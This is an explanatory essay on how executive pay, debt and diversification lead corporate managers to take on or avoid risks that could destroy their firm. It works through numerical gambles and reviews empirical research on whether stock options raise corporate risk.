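# When executives gain from risks that could destroy their firm

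## What does it mean for a leader's payoff to part from the firm's survival?

The executives who run a large company usually own only a small part of it. They decide which projects to attempt with money from shareholders and lenders, in a business that employees and customers also depend on. These groups don't share the gains and losses from a big project evenly. An executive may make a fortune if the project succeeds and lose little more than a job if it fails and destroys the company. Or the executive may have so much tied up in the company that any serious risk looks frightening. Which is true depends on how the company pays its executives, what else they own and who else bears the loss. Researchers have studied this mostly in listed companies and banks, but the same reasoning applies to a startup or an AI developer.

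Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, would never watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" that partners give their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave that complaint its modern form. It describes a principal who engages an agent to do a job that involves making decisions. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes make decisions the principal would not have chosen. This conflict is the agency problem. The principal can spend money on watching the agent, through audits or budget limits, and the agent can spend money on reassuring the principal, but some loss remains. Jensen and Meckling call the sum of both kinds of spending and the remaining loss "agency costs". They thought it generally impossible to eliminate these costs for free.

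Much of their paper concerns managers who take perks at the shareholders' expense. A disagreement between managers and shareholders about risk is harder to spot, because a reckless bet may succeed and the accounts don't show the risks a manager was too timid to take.

### Two gambles

Suppose a company with no debt is worth $100 million, and its manager can leave it as it is or stake all of it on one project. Gamble A gives an even chance that the company will be worth $180 million or nothing. Its expected value, the average of the two outcomes, is $90 million, so the gamble loses the owners $10 million on average.

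Suppose the manager owns no shares but expects $1 million of future salary, which stops if the company fails and doesn't rise if gamble A succeeds. The gamble then costs the manager $0.5 million in expectation, so the manager wants to avoid it, as the owners do.

Suppose the manager is paid in stock options instead. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it is worth exercising only if the share price rises above that. The manager holds options on 1% of the company, exercisable at a company value of $100 million, so buying the 1% would cost $1 million. If gamble A succeeds, that 1% is worth $1.8 million and the manager gains $0.8 million. If it fails, the manager lets the options lapse and pays nothing. On average, the manager gains $0.4 million from a gamble that costs the owners an average of $10 million. If the company's value had stayed at $100 million, the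 options would have earned the manager nothing.

Options have this effect because their payoff is convex: it rises faster with good outcomes than it falls with bad ones. Chicago Booth Review (2014) describes the upside as potentially unlimited and the downside as stopping at zero. Wider swings therefore make options more valuable even when the company is worth no more on average. An even chance of $150 million or $50 million would bring the option-holder $0.25 million in expectation. An even chance of $200 million or nothing would bring $0.5 million, though the company's expected value is $100 million in both cases. (Researchers measure this sensitivity to volatility as vega, and the sensitivity of an executive's wealth to the share price itself as delta.)

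Gamble B raises the good outcome to $240 million, and the bad outcome is still nothing. The expected value rises to $120 million, so the owners gain $20 million in expectation, although the company still fails half the time.

| Average gain or loss, compared with doing nothing | Gamble A: $180m or nothing | Gamble B: $240m or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the whole company | −$10m | +$20m |
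| Manager with $1m of future salary | −$0.5m | −$0.5m |
| Manager with options on 1% | +$0.4m | +$0.7m |
| Chance that the company survives | 50% | 50% |

The salaried manager refuses both gambles and the manager with options accepts both. The owners would refuse A and accept B, so neither form of pay leads a manager to choose as they would. A manager with 1% of the ordinary shares would lose $0.1 million on A and gain $0.2 million on B, and so would make the same choices as the owners.

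That last claim holds only for a manager who cares only about the average payoff, and most people don't think that way. A risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value, and someone risk-averse enough will turn down a gamble even if its expected value is higher. An owner whose whole fortune is invested in this company, as a founder's often is, might well refuse gamble B.

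Diversification, which means spreading wealth over many assets, makes an owner less dependent on any one company's survival. Imagine an investor with equal stakes in 100 such companies, each of which takes its own gamble B. About 50 of the companies fail. The investor still ends up 20% richer on average, and loses money only if 41 or fewer of the gambles succeed, which has about a 4% chance of happening. Diversification removes less risk from real shares, because many of them fall together. Jensen and Meckling cite a study of New York Stock Exchange securities in which spreading money equally over 40 randomly chosen ones removed about 55% of the risk, on average. The remaining risk matters if the companies' gambles are the kind that would all go wrong at once. Even so, a diversified shareholder has less to fear from a coin-toss over one company's existence than its manager does.

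### Good for whom?

A manager who turns down gamble B protects the company but lets down its shareholders. Whether a choice is "reckless" or "prudent" therefore depends on the standard used to judge it. Three common standards are the company's value to its shareholders, its survival, and the interests of everyone else its failure would hurt.

Shareholder value favours B and rejects A. But even this standard can be read in more than one way, because shareholders own other things. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the plaintiff argued that since prudent investors diversify, directors must owe their duties to shareholders as diversified investors. Vice Chancellor Laster said that under the standard rule, directors serve shareholders as investors in that one corporation, a point so basic that no Delaware decision had needed to state it. The difference matters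 when one company's gamble could damage others. An investor who also holds shares in that company's suppliers and rivals would count the harm to them, but a director who considers only the value of the one company would not.

A firm survives if it continues as a going concern. By that standard A and B are equally bad, since each carries a 50% chance that the company will close. Jensen and Meckling argue that a firm is a legal fiction, a meeting point for contracts among people, and that it is a mistake to credit it with motives of its own. On their view, survival matters because particular people lose when the company closes. Survival also differs from avoiding bankruptcy. Shareholders can lose their whole claim, and managers their jobs, while the business continues under new control because it is worth more running than broken up.

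Once the company borrows, the owners may favor gamble A because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but no more. Suppose the $100 million company owes $60 million, which leaves the owners a stake of $40 million. If gamble A succeeds, the owners repay the debt and keep $120 million. If it fails, they get nothing and owe nothing. Their stake is now worth $60 million on average, a gain of $20 million. The creditors now have an even chance of being repaid, so they lose $30 million in expectation. The gamble still destroys $10 million of value on average, but the owners now want to take it. If they had to cover the unpaid debt themselves, their expected stake would fall to $30 million and they would refuse.

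Jensen and Meckling point out that limited liability shifts the risk of failure to creditors rather than removing it. Owners are more tempted to shift risk this way as their own stake shrinks. Jensen and Meckling observe that nobody will lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur has invested $10,000. They compare that entrepreneur to someone who plays poker on borrowed money with only a small stake to lose.

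Lenders anticipate this temptation, so they charge more interest or restrict the borrower through the loan terms. In Jensen and Meckling's account, the owner therefore pays for the temptation in advance. The law has also given creditors some help. After the Delaware decision *Credit Lyonnais*, lawyers advised boards that directors of a company in or near insolvency owed duties to its creditors as well as its shareholders. Law Journal Newsletters' *Did the Delaware Supreme Court Break the 'Directors' Shield'?* (2007) describes how this reading shielded directors from shareholders who sued them for protecting creditors, before the state's Supreme Court took up the question.

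Staff and customers can partly protect themselves. Jensen and Meckling expected a company close to bankruptcy to pay its executives higher salaries to make up for the risk of unemployment. They also thought that buyers of large computers had an interest in the manufacturer's survival much like a bondholder's, because they relied on the manufacturer for maintenance and new software.

Members of the public who have no dealings with the company can't charge it for the risk they bear. Suppose a failure of gamble B would also do $50 million of damage to outsiders, whom a worthless company could not compensate. The expected harm to them is $25 million, which is more than the $20 million the owners expect to gain. The owners would still want their manager to take the gamble, because they still expect to profit. A manager who takes it is serving the shareholders, so the harm to outsiders is not an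 agency problem between manager and shareholder. Tying the manager's pay more closely to the share price would not prevent it.

### The older worry, and the cure for it

The traditional complaint about managers is that they are too cautious. A shareholder can own many companies, but an executive has one job and often much of a personal fortune in the same firm. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Corporate Bosses, Given Fewer Stock Options, Turn Risk-Averse*, executives naturally prioritize avoiding career-ending mistakes, while shareholders want growth, which requires taking some chances. Jensen and Meckling had also noticed that managers have reason to avoid bankruptcy, even against the shareholders' interest, if they earn more than they could elsewhere, if their skills suit only this firm, or if they would struggle to find other work.

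Managers can make their jobs safer by having the firm buy an unrelated business. A steelmaker that acquires a food company, for example, has steadier earnings. Shareholders gain little, since they could have bought shares in both companies, but the manager has no other way to spread the risk of dismissal. *Do Managerial Motives Influence Firm Risk Reduction Strategies?* (1995) reports that chief executives with more of their personal wealth in the firm's equity tended to diversify the firm. If that wealth was their motive, giving executives more ordinary shares can make them more careful than diversified shareholders would like. The evidence on mergers is open to argument, however. Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin (1998), in *Agency problems as antecedents to unrelated mergers and diversification*, re-examined the assumptions and method of the study most often cited for this behaviour.

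Pay did little to offset this caution. Jensen and Murphy found in *CEO Incentives* (2010, a reprint of their 1990 Harvard Business Review article) that in the 1970s and 1980s a chief executive's pay changed by only about $3 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. An executive paid this way could lose their job if a venture failed but would gain little if it succeeded.

Options were supposed to correct this. Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017), in *Executive Compensation*, a survey of the field, explain that options have no role in several standard models. If a manager decides only how hard to work, ordinary shares do better, because a risk-averse person places a low value on volatile options. Options become useful when the manager also decides how much risk the company takes. Their convex payoff then counteracts the manager's risk aversion, so the manager becomes willing to accept a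 worthwhile but risky project they would otherwise have turned down.

Actual contracts look roughly as though boards reason this way. *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, in the Review of Finance, summarises a model that matched the pay of 1,707 American chief executives much better once it included incentives to take risk. The best contract in that model protects the executive from bad outcomes and is convex over average ones. It flattens for the best outcomes, where the executive is very rich and cares less about further wealth.

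In *Gagliardi v. Trifoods International*, Chancellor William T. Allen reasoned that shareholders themselves benefit when directors who act in good faith don't have to fear liability for negligence.

Hall and Murphy (2003), in *The Trouble with Stock Options*, estimated that the average yearly option grant to the chief executive of an S&P 500 company rose from about $800,000 in 1992 to nearly $7.2 million in 2000. Murphy later wrote in ProMarket that the boom was largely an unintended consequence of what Congress had done, so boards' efforts to make executives less timid probably don't explain all of it. In the 2000s, stock that depends on performance targets replaced options as the largest part of American chief executives' pay.

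According to Chicago Booth Review, the commission that the US government set up to investigate the 2007–10 financial crisis blamed stock options for encouraging both risk and debt. Edmans and colleagues distinguish "good" risk-taking, which raises the firm's value, from "bad" risk-taking, which lowers it. They knew of no model that worked out the best mix of pay for a manager who might do either.

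As a crude version of the problem, suppose a manager offered the two gambles has the $1 million of future salary and some options, and cares only about the average result. With options on less than about 0.7% of the company, the manager refuses both gambles, and the shareholders miss the good one. Between 0.7% and 1.25%, the manager accepts B and refuses A, as diversified shareholders would want. Above 1.25%, the manager also accepts A, risking the whole company on a bet that loses money on average. A risk-averse manager would need more options before accepting either gamble, and a pay statement doesn't show how risk-averse a real executive is. Boards that try to correct caution therefore don't know the right range, and the evidence has to show when they overshoot it.

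## When does option-like pay make a manager prefer a losing gamble?

Smith and Stulz (1985), in *The Determinants of Firms' Hedging Policies*, explained why some companies hedge, and in doing so gave an early version of the case for using options to offset a manager's risk aversion. Hedging means taking a position that offsets a risk, as an airline does when it fixes the price of next year's fuel. A manager with a lot of wealth in the company wants it to hedge, even where diversified shareholders wouldn't care. Convex pay weakens that preference, and pay that is convex enough outweighs it.

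Later theorists pointed out that options can also discourage risk-taking, because an executive whose options are already valuable has a lot to lose and may become more cautious than one who holds ordinary shares. Gamble A, an even chance that a $100 million company becomes worth $180 million or nothing, shows both effects.

### One manager, two sets of options

Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function, which converts wealth into a measure of satisfaction. A common choice is the logarithm of wealth. A manager with logarithmic utility gains as much satisfaction when their wealth rises from $1 million to $2 million as when it rises from $2 million to $4 million. A gamble's "certainty equivalent" is the sure sum the manager would value equally. For an even chance of two levels of wealth, it is the square root of their product. An even chance of $1 million or $4 million is therefore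 worth a sure $2 million to this manager, although the average is $2.5 million.

Suppose the manager has $1 million of other wealth and holds options on 1% of the company, exercisable at a company value of $100 million. Gamble A leaves the manager with $1.8 million if it succeeds and $1 million if it fails, which the manager values the same as a sure $1.34 million. The manager accepts, because turning the gamble down leaves the options worthless and the manager with only $1 million. A more risk-averse manager would also accept, since failure leaves the manager no poorer than turning the gamble down.

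Now suppose the board granted the options years ago, when the company was small, and they are exercisable at $20 million. They are already worth $0.8 million. Success would double that to $1.6 million and failure would wipe it out, so on average the manager neither gains nor loses. But the manager has $1.8 million in total without the gamble, and an even chance of $2.6 million or $1 million with it. A manager with logarithmic utility values that chance the same as a certain $1.61 million, so this manager refuses gamble A and would pay up to about $188,000 to avoid it.

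Traders would call the options exercisable at $100 million "at the money", because the exercise price equals the current price, and those exercisable at $20 million deep "in the money". An option is "out of the money" when its exercise price is above the current price.

Logarithmic utility describes someone fairly bold, with a risk aversion of one on the usual scale. *Financing Decisions When Managers Are Risk Averse* (Lewellen, 2003) starts from a value of two and places even that at the low end of published estimates. A manager with a risk aversion of two would pay about $356,000 to avoid gamble A.

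### How delta and vega pull against each other

A grant of options normally raises both delta, the change in an executive's wealth when the share price moves (usually by 1%), and vega, the change in the value of their holdings when the share price becomes more volatile. In *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, Shue and Townsend (2017) describe the effects using terms the financial economist Stephen Ross introduced in 2004. The "convexity effect" works through vega and makes risk more attractive. The "magnification effect" works through delta and makes risk less attractive to a risk-averse executive, because each movement in the share price now has a larger impact on their wealth. Theory alone can't determine which effect is stronger.

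A little algebra shows what the answer depends on. Let W be the manager's wealth when the company is worth V. Write W′ for the slope of that relation, which is what delta measures, and W″ for its curvature, which is where vega comes from. If *a* is the manager's own risk aversion at that level of wealth, the manager's aversion to a small risk in the company's value is

*a* × W′ − W″ ÷ W′

Ordinary shares have slope but no curvature, so only the first term remains, and a larger stake makes the manager more cautious. Options add to both terms. If the total is negative, the manager wants risk for its own sake. The second term divides curvature by slope. This is close to a recommendation in the pay model summarised in the Review of Finance, that researchers should judge an executive's incentive to take risk by vega relative to delta, since vega alone ignores the caution that comes from a large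 stake.

Suppose a manager of a company worth $100 million has one of three holdings, each worth $0.8 million today: ordinary shares, options on 1% of the company exercisable at a company value of $20 million, or options on 2% exercisable at $60 million. If the company's value rises by 1%, the shares gain $8,000, the first options $10,000 and the second $20,000. Now suppose the manager faces a bet that would leave the company equally likely to be worth $130 million or $70 million. With $1 million of other wealth and logarithmic utility, the manager would pay about $16,000 to avoid the bet when holding the shares, $25,000 with the first options and $103,000 with the second. Neither outcome takes the company below the exercise price, so the options magnify the manager's gains and losses without limiting the losses.

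Lewellen found the same pattern in a calculation based on typical figures for large American companies. In one example, an executive has 90% of their wealth in the firm, with 100,000 shares and 600,000 options, and the share price is 1.3 times the exercise price. When the company raises its debt by ten percentage points of its value, the shares become more volatile and the certainty equivalent of the executive's wealth falls by 4.9%. It would have fallen by 1.2% if the executive had held only shares of the same market value. For out-of-the-money options, the effect reversed but was small. An executive can also become more cautious as the share price rises, with no change in the contract. In another of Lewellen's examples, the executive's loss from the same extra debt grew from about 2% to 8% of their wealth as the share price climbed from $30, where the options were at the money, to $45.

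This is a problem for anyone who uses a standard option-pricing formula to estimate an executive's appetite for risk. The Black–Scholes formula assumes that the holder can trade freely, so higher volatility always raises the option's calculated value. Lewellen calculated incentives for executives at 1,587 companies, first with that formula and then with an allowance for risk aversion. The correlation between the two sets of figures was negative and close to zero.

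Gamble A differs from a moderate rise in borrowing because it could take the company far below the exercise price. The manager with options exercisable at $60 million would pay $103,000 to avoid the modest bet, yet accepts gamble A. Failure costs this manager $0.8 million, the same as if the company had slipped to $60 million, while success adds $1.6 million. The gamble is worth a sure $1.84 million, against $1.8 million for doing nothing. The difference is small, and a manager with a risk aversion of two would refuse. Still, the example shows that options can leave a manager timid about ordinary fluctuations but willing to risk the company's survival, so calculations about small changes in volatility don't settle how an executive would treat a risk of ruin.

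*Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) models a risk-averse manager who holds an option on the assets they control and can continually adjust the assets' risk. As the assets' value falls towards zero, the volatility the manager chooses rises without limit. The option always ends up either deep in or deep out of the money. Yet the manager sometimes chooses less risk than they would with their own money, and giving them more options reduces the volatility further. An earlier version, *The Optimal Dynamic Investment Policy for A Fund Manager* (Carpenter, 1997), applies the model to a fund manager who earns a performance fee and finds that the manager takes less risk as the fund grows. The same contract can therefore encourage either extreme risk-taking or caution, depending on how the assets have performed.

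Boards can accidentally make managers more cautious. Options typically vest over several years, so managers must wait to exercise them. Brisley (2004), in *Executive Stock Options*, observes that the options may climb deep into the money during the wait and make the manager more risk averse in choosing projects. Brisley proposes letting a larger proportion vest as the share price rises, so that a successful manager can exchange some options that have lost their convexity.

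### What wealth elsewhere does

Suppose the manager has $20 million of other wealth instead of $1 million, and the options are still exercisable at $20 million. Gamble A then offers an even chance of ending with $21.6 million or $20 million, against a certain $20.8 million without it. The manager still refuses the gamble, but would pay only about $15,000 to avoid it, because the possible loss of $0.8 million is now under 4% of the manager's wealth rather than 44%.

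Selling shares or options makes an executive less cautious, because it leaves less of their wealth at stake in the company and more of it safe if the company fails. In the model in *Measuring Investment Distortions when Risk-Averse Managers Decide Whether to Undertake Risky Projects* (Parrino, Poteshman and Weisbach, 2002), more wealth outside the firm had much the same effect as lower risk aversion.

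Less caution can benefit shareholders. With $1 million of other wealth, the manager holding options exercisable at $20 million also turns down gamble B, an even chance of $240 million or nothing. With $20 million of other wealth, the manager accepts it. The shareholders then gain $20 million on average, but the company takes on a 50% chance of failure.

More generally, when a gamble has an even chance of total failure, the manager's choice depends on how much the company would be worth after success. Diversified owners would want at least $200 million, because below that the gamble loses money on average.

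| What the manager holds | Success needed, with $1m of other wealth | Success needed, with $20m of other wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Shares worth $0.8m | $280m | $204m |
| Options on 1%, exercisable at $20m | $244m | $183m |
| Options on 2%, exercisable at $60m | $172m | $142m |
| Options on 1%, exercisable at $100m | Anything above $100m | Anything above $100m |

Outside wealth lowers the shareholding manager's threshold to near the owners' $200 million, but not below it, so the manager accepts a losing gamble only with convex pay. With such pay, outside wealth widens the range of losing gambles the manager will take, except when the options are at the money, because those options give the manager nothing to protect.

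### Which risks the options reward

Executives generally can't bet against their own company. American rules stop them from selling its shares short, which would let them profit from a fall in the share price. But they can get rid of some risks privately by trading in the wider market.

Suppose gamble A would succeed exactly when the stock market rises. The manager with $1 million of other wealth and options exercisable at $20 million could place a private bet that pays $0.8 million if the market falls and costs $0.8 million if it rises. The manager would then have $1.8 million either way, removing the $188,000 reason for refusing. If success brought $190 million instead of $180 million, a hedged manager would accept the gamble, although the owners would still lose $5 million on average. A manager could not hedge this way if the gamble depended on whether one drug passes its trials.

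An executive can hedge "systematic" risk, which moves with the whole market, but not "idiosyncratic" risk, which is specific to one firm. In *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value*, Armstrong and Vashishtha (2012) therefore predict that, for a given vega, a risk-averse executive gains more from adding systematic risk than from adding the same amount of idiosyncratic risk. Their data on chief executives fit the prediction. They worry that options fail to encourage the projects shareholders most need, citing research that suggests the risk of a new technology is largely specific to the firms developing it until many others adopt it.

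Acharya and Bisin (2009), in *Managerial hedging, equity ownership, and firm value*, make a related argument about ordinary shares, using a model without options. They imagine the head of a drug company choosing between research on a new medicine and a sales push for existing ones. The research carries risks specific to the company, while sales of existing drugs depend more on global demand, which also affects its rivals. A manager who can hedge only the market-wide risk has reason to prefer the sales push, even if research would be worth more to investors. If managers everywhere do the same, companies' fortunes move together more closely, so the stock market as a whole becomes riskier and diversification gives investors less protection than they were counting on.

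Under this theory, options give an executive little incentive to take risks specific to the company if the executive has a lot to lose there. Hedging against the market does not protect valuable in-the-money options from those risks. If the options are at or out of the money, the executive has little need to hedge.

### Debt, and the last chance to recover

Ordinary shares become option-like when a company borrows. If the $100 million company owes $60 million, limited liability gives its shareholders much the same payoff as an option to buy the company for $60 million.

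Debt can lead the manager with $1 million of other wealth, logarithmic utility and 1% of the ordinary shares to accept gamble A. Without debt, the manager's shares are worth $1 million, and the manager would pay about $327,000 to avoid the gamble. With $60 million of debt, the shares are worth $0.4 million. Success would raise them to $1.2 million, while failure would cost the manager only the $0.4 million. Taking the gamble is now worth as much to the manager as a certain total wealth of $1.48 million, compared with $1.4 million from declining it. The manager therefore accepts, although no one has granted an option and the manager is as risk averse as before. This is risk-shifting, in which the gains go to owners or managers and the losses fall on creditors or others.

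Whether a manager prefers a losing gamble depends partly on how much debt the firm has. Parrino and colleagues modeled a typical listed company, with debt at about 22% of its capital, a manager with a risk aversion of two, and a potential project worth a fifth of its existing assets. The manager preferred safe projects, and would even accept some that lost money because they made the firm safer. A shareholder with no risk aversion would also have favored safer projects, because extra risk threatens the tax savings from debt and raises the expected costs of bankruptcy. Shareholders bear part of those costs because lenders charge a fair price for the risk when the company replaces its old debt. At high levels of debt, the gain at the creditors' expense outweighed these drawbacks, and managers had reason to accept losing projects that made the firm riskier.

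Parrino and colleagues also applied the model to 15 actual companies. They calculated that at all but one, an executive with a risk aversion of two would turn down some profitable projects, including ones less than twice as volatile as the company's existing business. These are predictions based on real contracts, and the study didn't observe executives turning down projects. The results suggest that risk-shifting is a danger for heavily indebted companies, but that excessive caution is the more common distortion.

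The incentive is strongest when failure is already close. Suppose the company's value has fallen to $50 million and the $60 million of debt is due tomorrow. If the manager does nothing, the creditors take the $50 million and the shares are worthless. The manager could instead take a gamble with a 10% chance of making the company worth $150 million and a 90% chance of leaving it with nothing. This would reduce the company's expected value from $50 million to $15 million. But shareholders would get $90 million if the gamble succeeded, so the expected value of their shares would rise from zero to $9 million. The creditors' expected repayment would fall from $50 million to $6 million.

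A manager who owns shares and has nothing else to lose in the firm accepts the gamble, however risk averse they are, because if it fails they lose only what they were about to lose anyway. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and the runaway volatility in Carpenter's model has the same cause. If the debt were due in ten years, the company might recover without a gamble, so the shares would still have some value, which their owners would have a reason to protect.

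### Paying managers like creditors

Lenders can use loan terms to limit how much a company invests. But as Edmans explained in City AM, a cap on investment limits good projects as well as bad ones, and a cap on executives' shareholdings weakens their incentive to work productively. His alternative is to make the executive a creditor too. Edmans and Liu (2011), in *Inside Debt*, argue that pay should include inside debt, meaning claims such as pensions and deferred pay that lose value if the firm goes bankrupt. These claims give the executive a share of the losses that risk-shifting would otherwise push onto lenders.

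The manager who accepted gamble A at the indebted company would refuse it if they also held a large enough company pension. The manager keeps the pension if the gamble succeeds and loses all of it if the gamble fails. A pension worth about $125,000 is enough if the manager has $1 million of other wealth, but it takes about $370,000 if the manager has $20 million. Inside debt such as this pension therefore has to be larger to restrain a manager who is already rich.

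A simpler fix would be a bonus that the company pays only if it stays solvent. Edmans and Liu think inside debt works better, because its value depends on how much remains in a bankruptcy as well as on whether one happens. Once bankruptcy looks certain, an executive with only the solvency bonus has no reason to care what creditors recover, while one who expects to recover part of a pension still wants the remaining assets to be worth as much as possible.

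A manager who held 1% of the indebted company's debt and 1% of its shares would gain nothing by moving money from lenders to shareholders. But Edmans and Liu find that equal proportions are usually inefficient. Shares do more to encourage effort, so the contract should normally give the manager a larger proportion of the firm's shares than of its debt. A larger proportion of the debt can make sense when bankruptcy is likely.

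Researchers long overlooked inside debt. In a 2010 post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Edmans and Liu explain that American companies disclosed little about it until new rules took effect in March 2007. The disclosures showed that some chief executives held more of their firm's debt than of its equity, so a study that counted only their shares and options could mistake a cautious executive for a bold one. Whether inside debt reduces risk in practice is an empirical question, and the theory covers only harm to the firm's creditors. An executive with a large pension could still favour a project that was safe for the company but dangerous for outsiders.

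### When the theory predicts excessive risk

Managers most clearly prefer a losing gamble when their options are far out of the money. Suppose a manager's options pay off only if the company is worth more than $150 million, and it is now worth $100 million. A safe project that would raise its value to $140 million earns the manager nothing, while Gamble A gives the manager an even chance of $0.3 million. A manager who thinks only of the options prefers the gamble, even though it loses the owners $10 million on average and the safe project would gain them $40 million.

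A short horizon can produce a similar preference, even in a manager who holds only ordinary shares. For example, a strategy might lift next year's profits, raising the company's market value from $100 million to $120 million, but create an even chance of collapse the year after. A manager who can sell 1% of the company before the danger appears gains $0.2 million, while one who must hold the shares for three years bears the risk of collapse. The early seller gains only if buyers don't know about the risk. If they did, they would pay about $60 million for the company, and the manager would lose money by choosing the strategy. Approaching retirement also shortens the horizon, because an executive who is about to leave has little future salary to protect.

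Theory therefore predicts excessive risk when executives' options are far from paying out, they hold much of their wealth outside the firm, debt is high and their horizon is short. Options far from paying out, heavy debt and the chance to sell before a hidden loss appears all reward executives for gambles that lose money on average. Outside wealth mainly removes the fear that would otherwise hold them back. A rich executive who holds ordinary shares in a company without debt and can't sell them early has little reason to take such a gamble, but also little reason to refuse one that gains money on average and could destroy the company.

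## Do stock options make executives of ordinary companies take more risk?

Companies whose chief executives hold more options tend to be riskier. Guay (1999) found that share prices swung more widely at companies where the chief executive's whole holding of shares and options was more convex, according to *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013). Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006) found that higher vega went with more spending on research and development (R&D), less on property and equipment, more debt and a narrower range of industries, according to *The Effect of Option Grants on Managerial Risk Taking* (2022), a systematic review.

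These correlations don't show that options cause risk. A young technology company might pay in options because it is short of cash, and it would be risky however it paid. Bold executives may also end up in jobs that pay in options because, as Armstrong and Vashishtha point out, they need less extra pay to make up for the uncertainty. Part of the link may also come from the way researchers calculate vega, usually with a pricing formula that takes the share's volatility as an input. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang warn in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* that this is likely to make vega mechanically related to volatility, the usual measure of risk.

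Coles and colleagues tried to deal with this by estimating two equations together, one for the effect of vega on risk and one for the effect of risk on vega. They found effects in both directions. But the method requires a factor that affects either vega or risk and not the other, and Gormley and colleagues object that this meant assuming that the riskiness of a firm's business environment doesn't affect which projects it chooses. Billings, Moon and colleagues (2020) also note, in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?*, that the link between vega and R&D lost statistical significance in the original study once Coles and colleagues compared each company only with itself over time. Billings and colleagues did find a link within companies, using nearly twice as many years of data.

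### Raises that came on schedule

A better test would use increases in option pay that are unrelated to the risks a company faces. Shue and Townsend found such increases in the way boards schedule option grants. Many boards plan grants in cycles, most often of two years. Some keep the dollar value of the yearly grant fixed within a cycle, and it tends to jump when a new cycle starts. In 90% of cases a cycle lasted as long as the one before it, so if a chief executive's cycles began in 1990 and 1992, the next jump was likely in 1994. Shue and Townsend used this pattern to predict the jumps at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, between 1992 and 2010. New grants rose by about 15% more in the predicted years than in other years.

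Other boards fix the number of options, which allowed a second test. Suppose two chief executives each receive 28,128 options worth $1 million, and the share price then rises by 20%. At the next grant, an executive on a fixed-number plan gets another 28,128 options, now worth $1.2 million, while one on a fixed-value plan gets fewer options, still worth $1 million. So when share prices rise across an industry, only the chief executives on fixed-number plans get an accidental raise in option pay.

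Both tests gave similar results. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. Volatility here is the standard deviation of a share's returns over a year. Median volatility in the sample was 29%, so the extra options would raise a typical company's volatility to about 30%.

Borrowing explained nearly half of the increase. The extra options raised a company's debt, as a share of the market value of its assets, by 0.7 to 1 percentage points. The estimated effects on investment were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. So executives given more options clearly borrowed more, but the evidence that they chose riskier projects is weaker.

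Shue and Townsend checked whether other changes at the firms followed the same schedule as the raises in option pay. They found that product announcements and business expansions were no more common in the predicted years, and that chief executives were no less likely to leave. In predicted years when option pay failed to rise, risk didn't rise significantly either. Gormley and colleagues criticized an earlier version of the study for assuming that boards choose the type and length of a plan without considering the consequences. In the 2017 version, Shue and Townsend say that their method works whatever a board's motive for choosing a plan, as long as the timing of the raises is accidental.

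The effect was three to five times as large when the new grant was large relative to the options an executive already held. That fits the theory that executives with large existing holdings are more protective of them. The estimates were also about twice as large in finance and high technology as elsewhere, but each group had so few companies that the difference could be due to chance. Scaling these results up to the whole economy would be a mistake. The volatility and debt of large listed companies stayed roughly level over the sample period, so other forces must have offset any effect of the options.

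### The 2005 accounting change

Until 2005, American companies could grant most options without reporting any cost. They could value an option at the gap between the share price and the exercise price on the day of the grant, which is zero when the two prices are equal. A new accounting rule, FAS 123R, required them to report an estimate of what each option was worth. Carline and colleagues cite an estimate that this could cut companies' reported earnings by 5% to 86%. The rule made options less attractive to companies but didn't change how options reward an executive for taking risk, so if options encourage risk, it should have fallen at the companies that cut back on them.

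Chava and Purnanandam (2010) concluded in *CEOs versus CFOs* that pay did affect financial policy. Companies whose chief executives had stronger incentives to take risk had more debt and less cash, and those whose chief financial officers had such incentives made riskier choices about when debt fell due. Chava and Purnanandam used the accounting change to argue that pay caused these differences. However, Billings and colleagues mention a study by Liu and Mauer that found that companies with higher vega held more cash. The results may differ because Liu and Mauer divided vega by the executive's total pay.

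Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, studied the same accounting change and reached a different conclusion. Options fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay, and vega fell too. Yet Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that companies adopted safer investment or financial policies, or became less risky overall. The companies that faced the largest accounting charges cut options the most. The size of the cut generally did not depend on how much a company stood to gain from bolder management, judged by its growth prospects and R&D spending.

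That last finding concerns why boards granted options, not how the options affected executives. A board might grant options because they look free in the accounts, and those options could still make its chief executive take more risk. Hayes and colleagues have good evidence that accounting mattered to boards, but the lack of a clear change in executives' behavior is harder to interpret.

Carline and colleagues later used the same rule and found that executives had started "playing it safe". They compared companies that had relied heavily on options with those that had not, before and after the change. Total risk fell by about 8% at the heavy users relative to the others. Their executives opened or expanded safer lines of business and closed riskier ones, without significantly changing how much they spent on R&D, equipment or acquisitions. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk*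 also reports more caution among oil and gas companies. Those that had paid their chief executives in options hedged much more after 2005, once the rule had taken effect.

One reason for the disagreement is that companies replaced options with bonuses and shares, which kept delta roughly where it was. Shue and Townsend argue that this makes it hard to isolate the effect of options, because shares also influence how much risk an executive wants to take. Many of the new shares also paid out like options. By 2008, nearly 40% of equity awards depended on performance targets, so the executive got nothing below a threshold and more as results improved above it. An executive who swapped options for such shares may have kept much of the old incentive to take risk, even though a vega calculated from options alone would show a steep fall. Option-like awards have remained common among the largest awards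 to chief executives. Of the 40 exceptionally large awards examined in Stanford Closer Look Series' *Swinging for the Fences*, 40% were shares with performance conditions, 23% were options with performance conditions, and only 8% were ordinary options.

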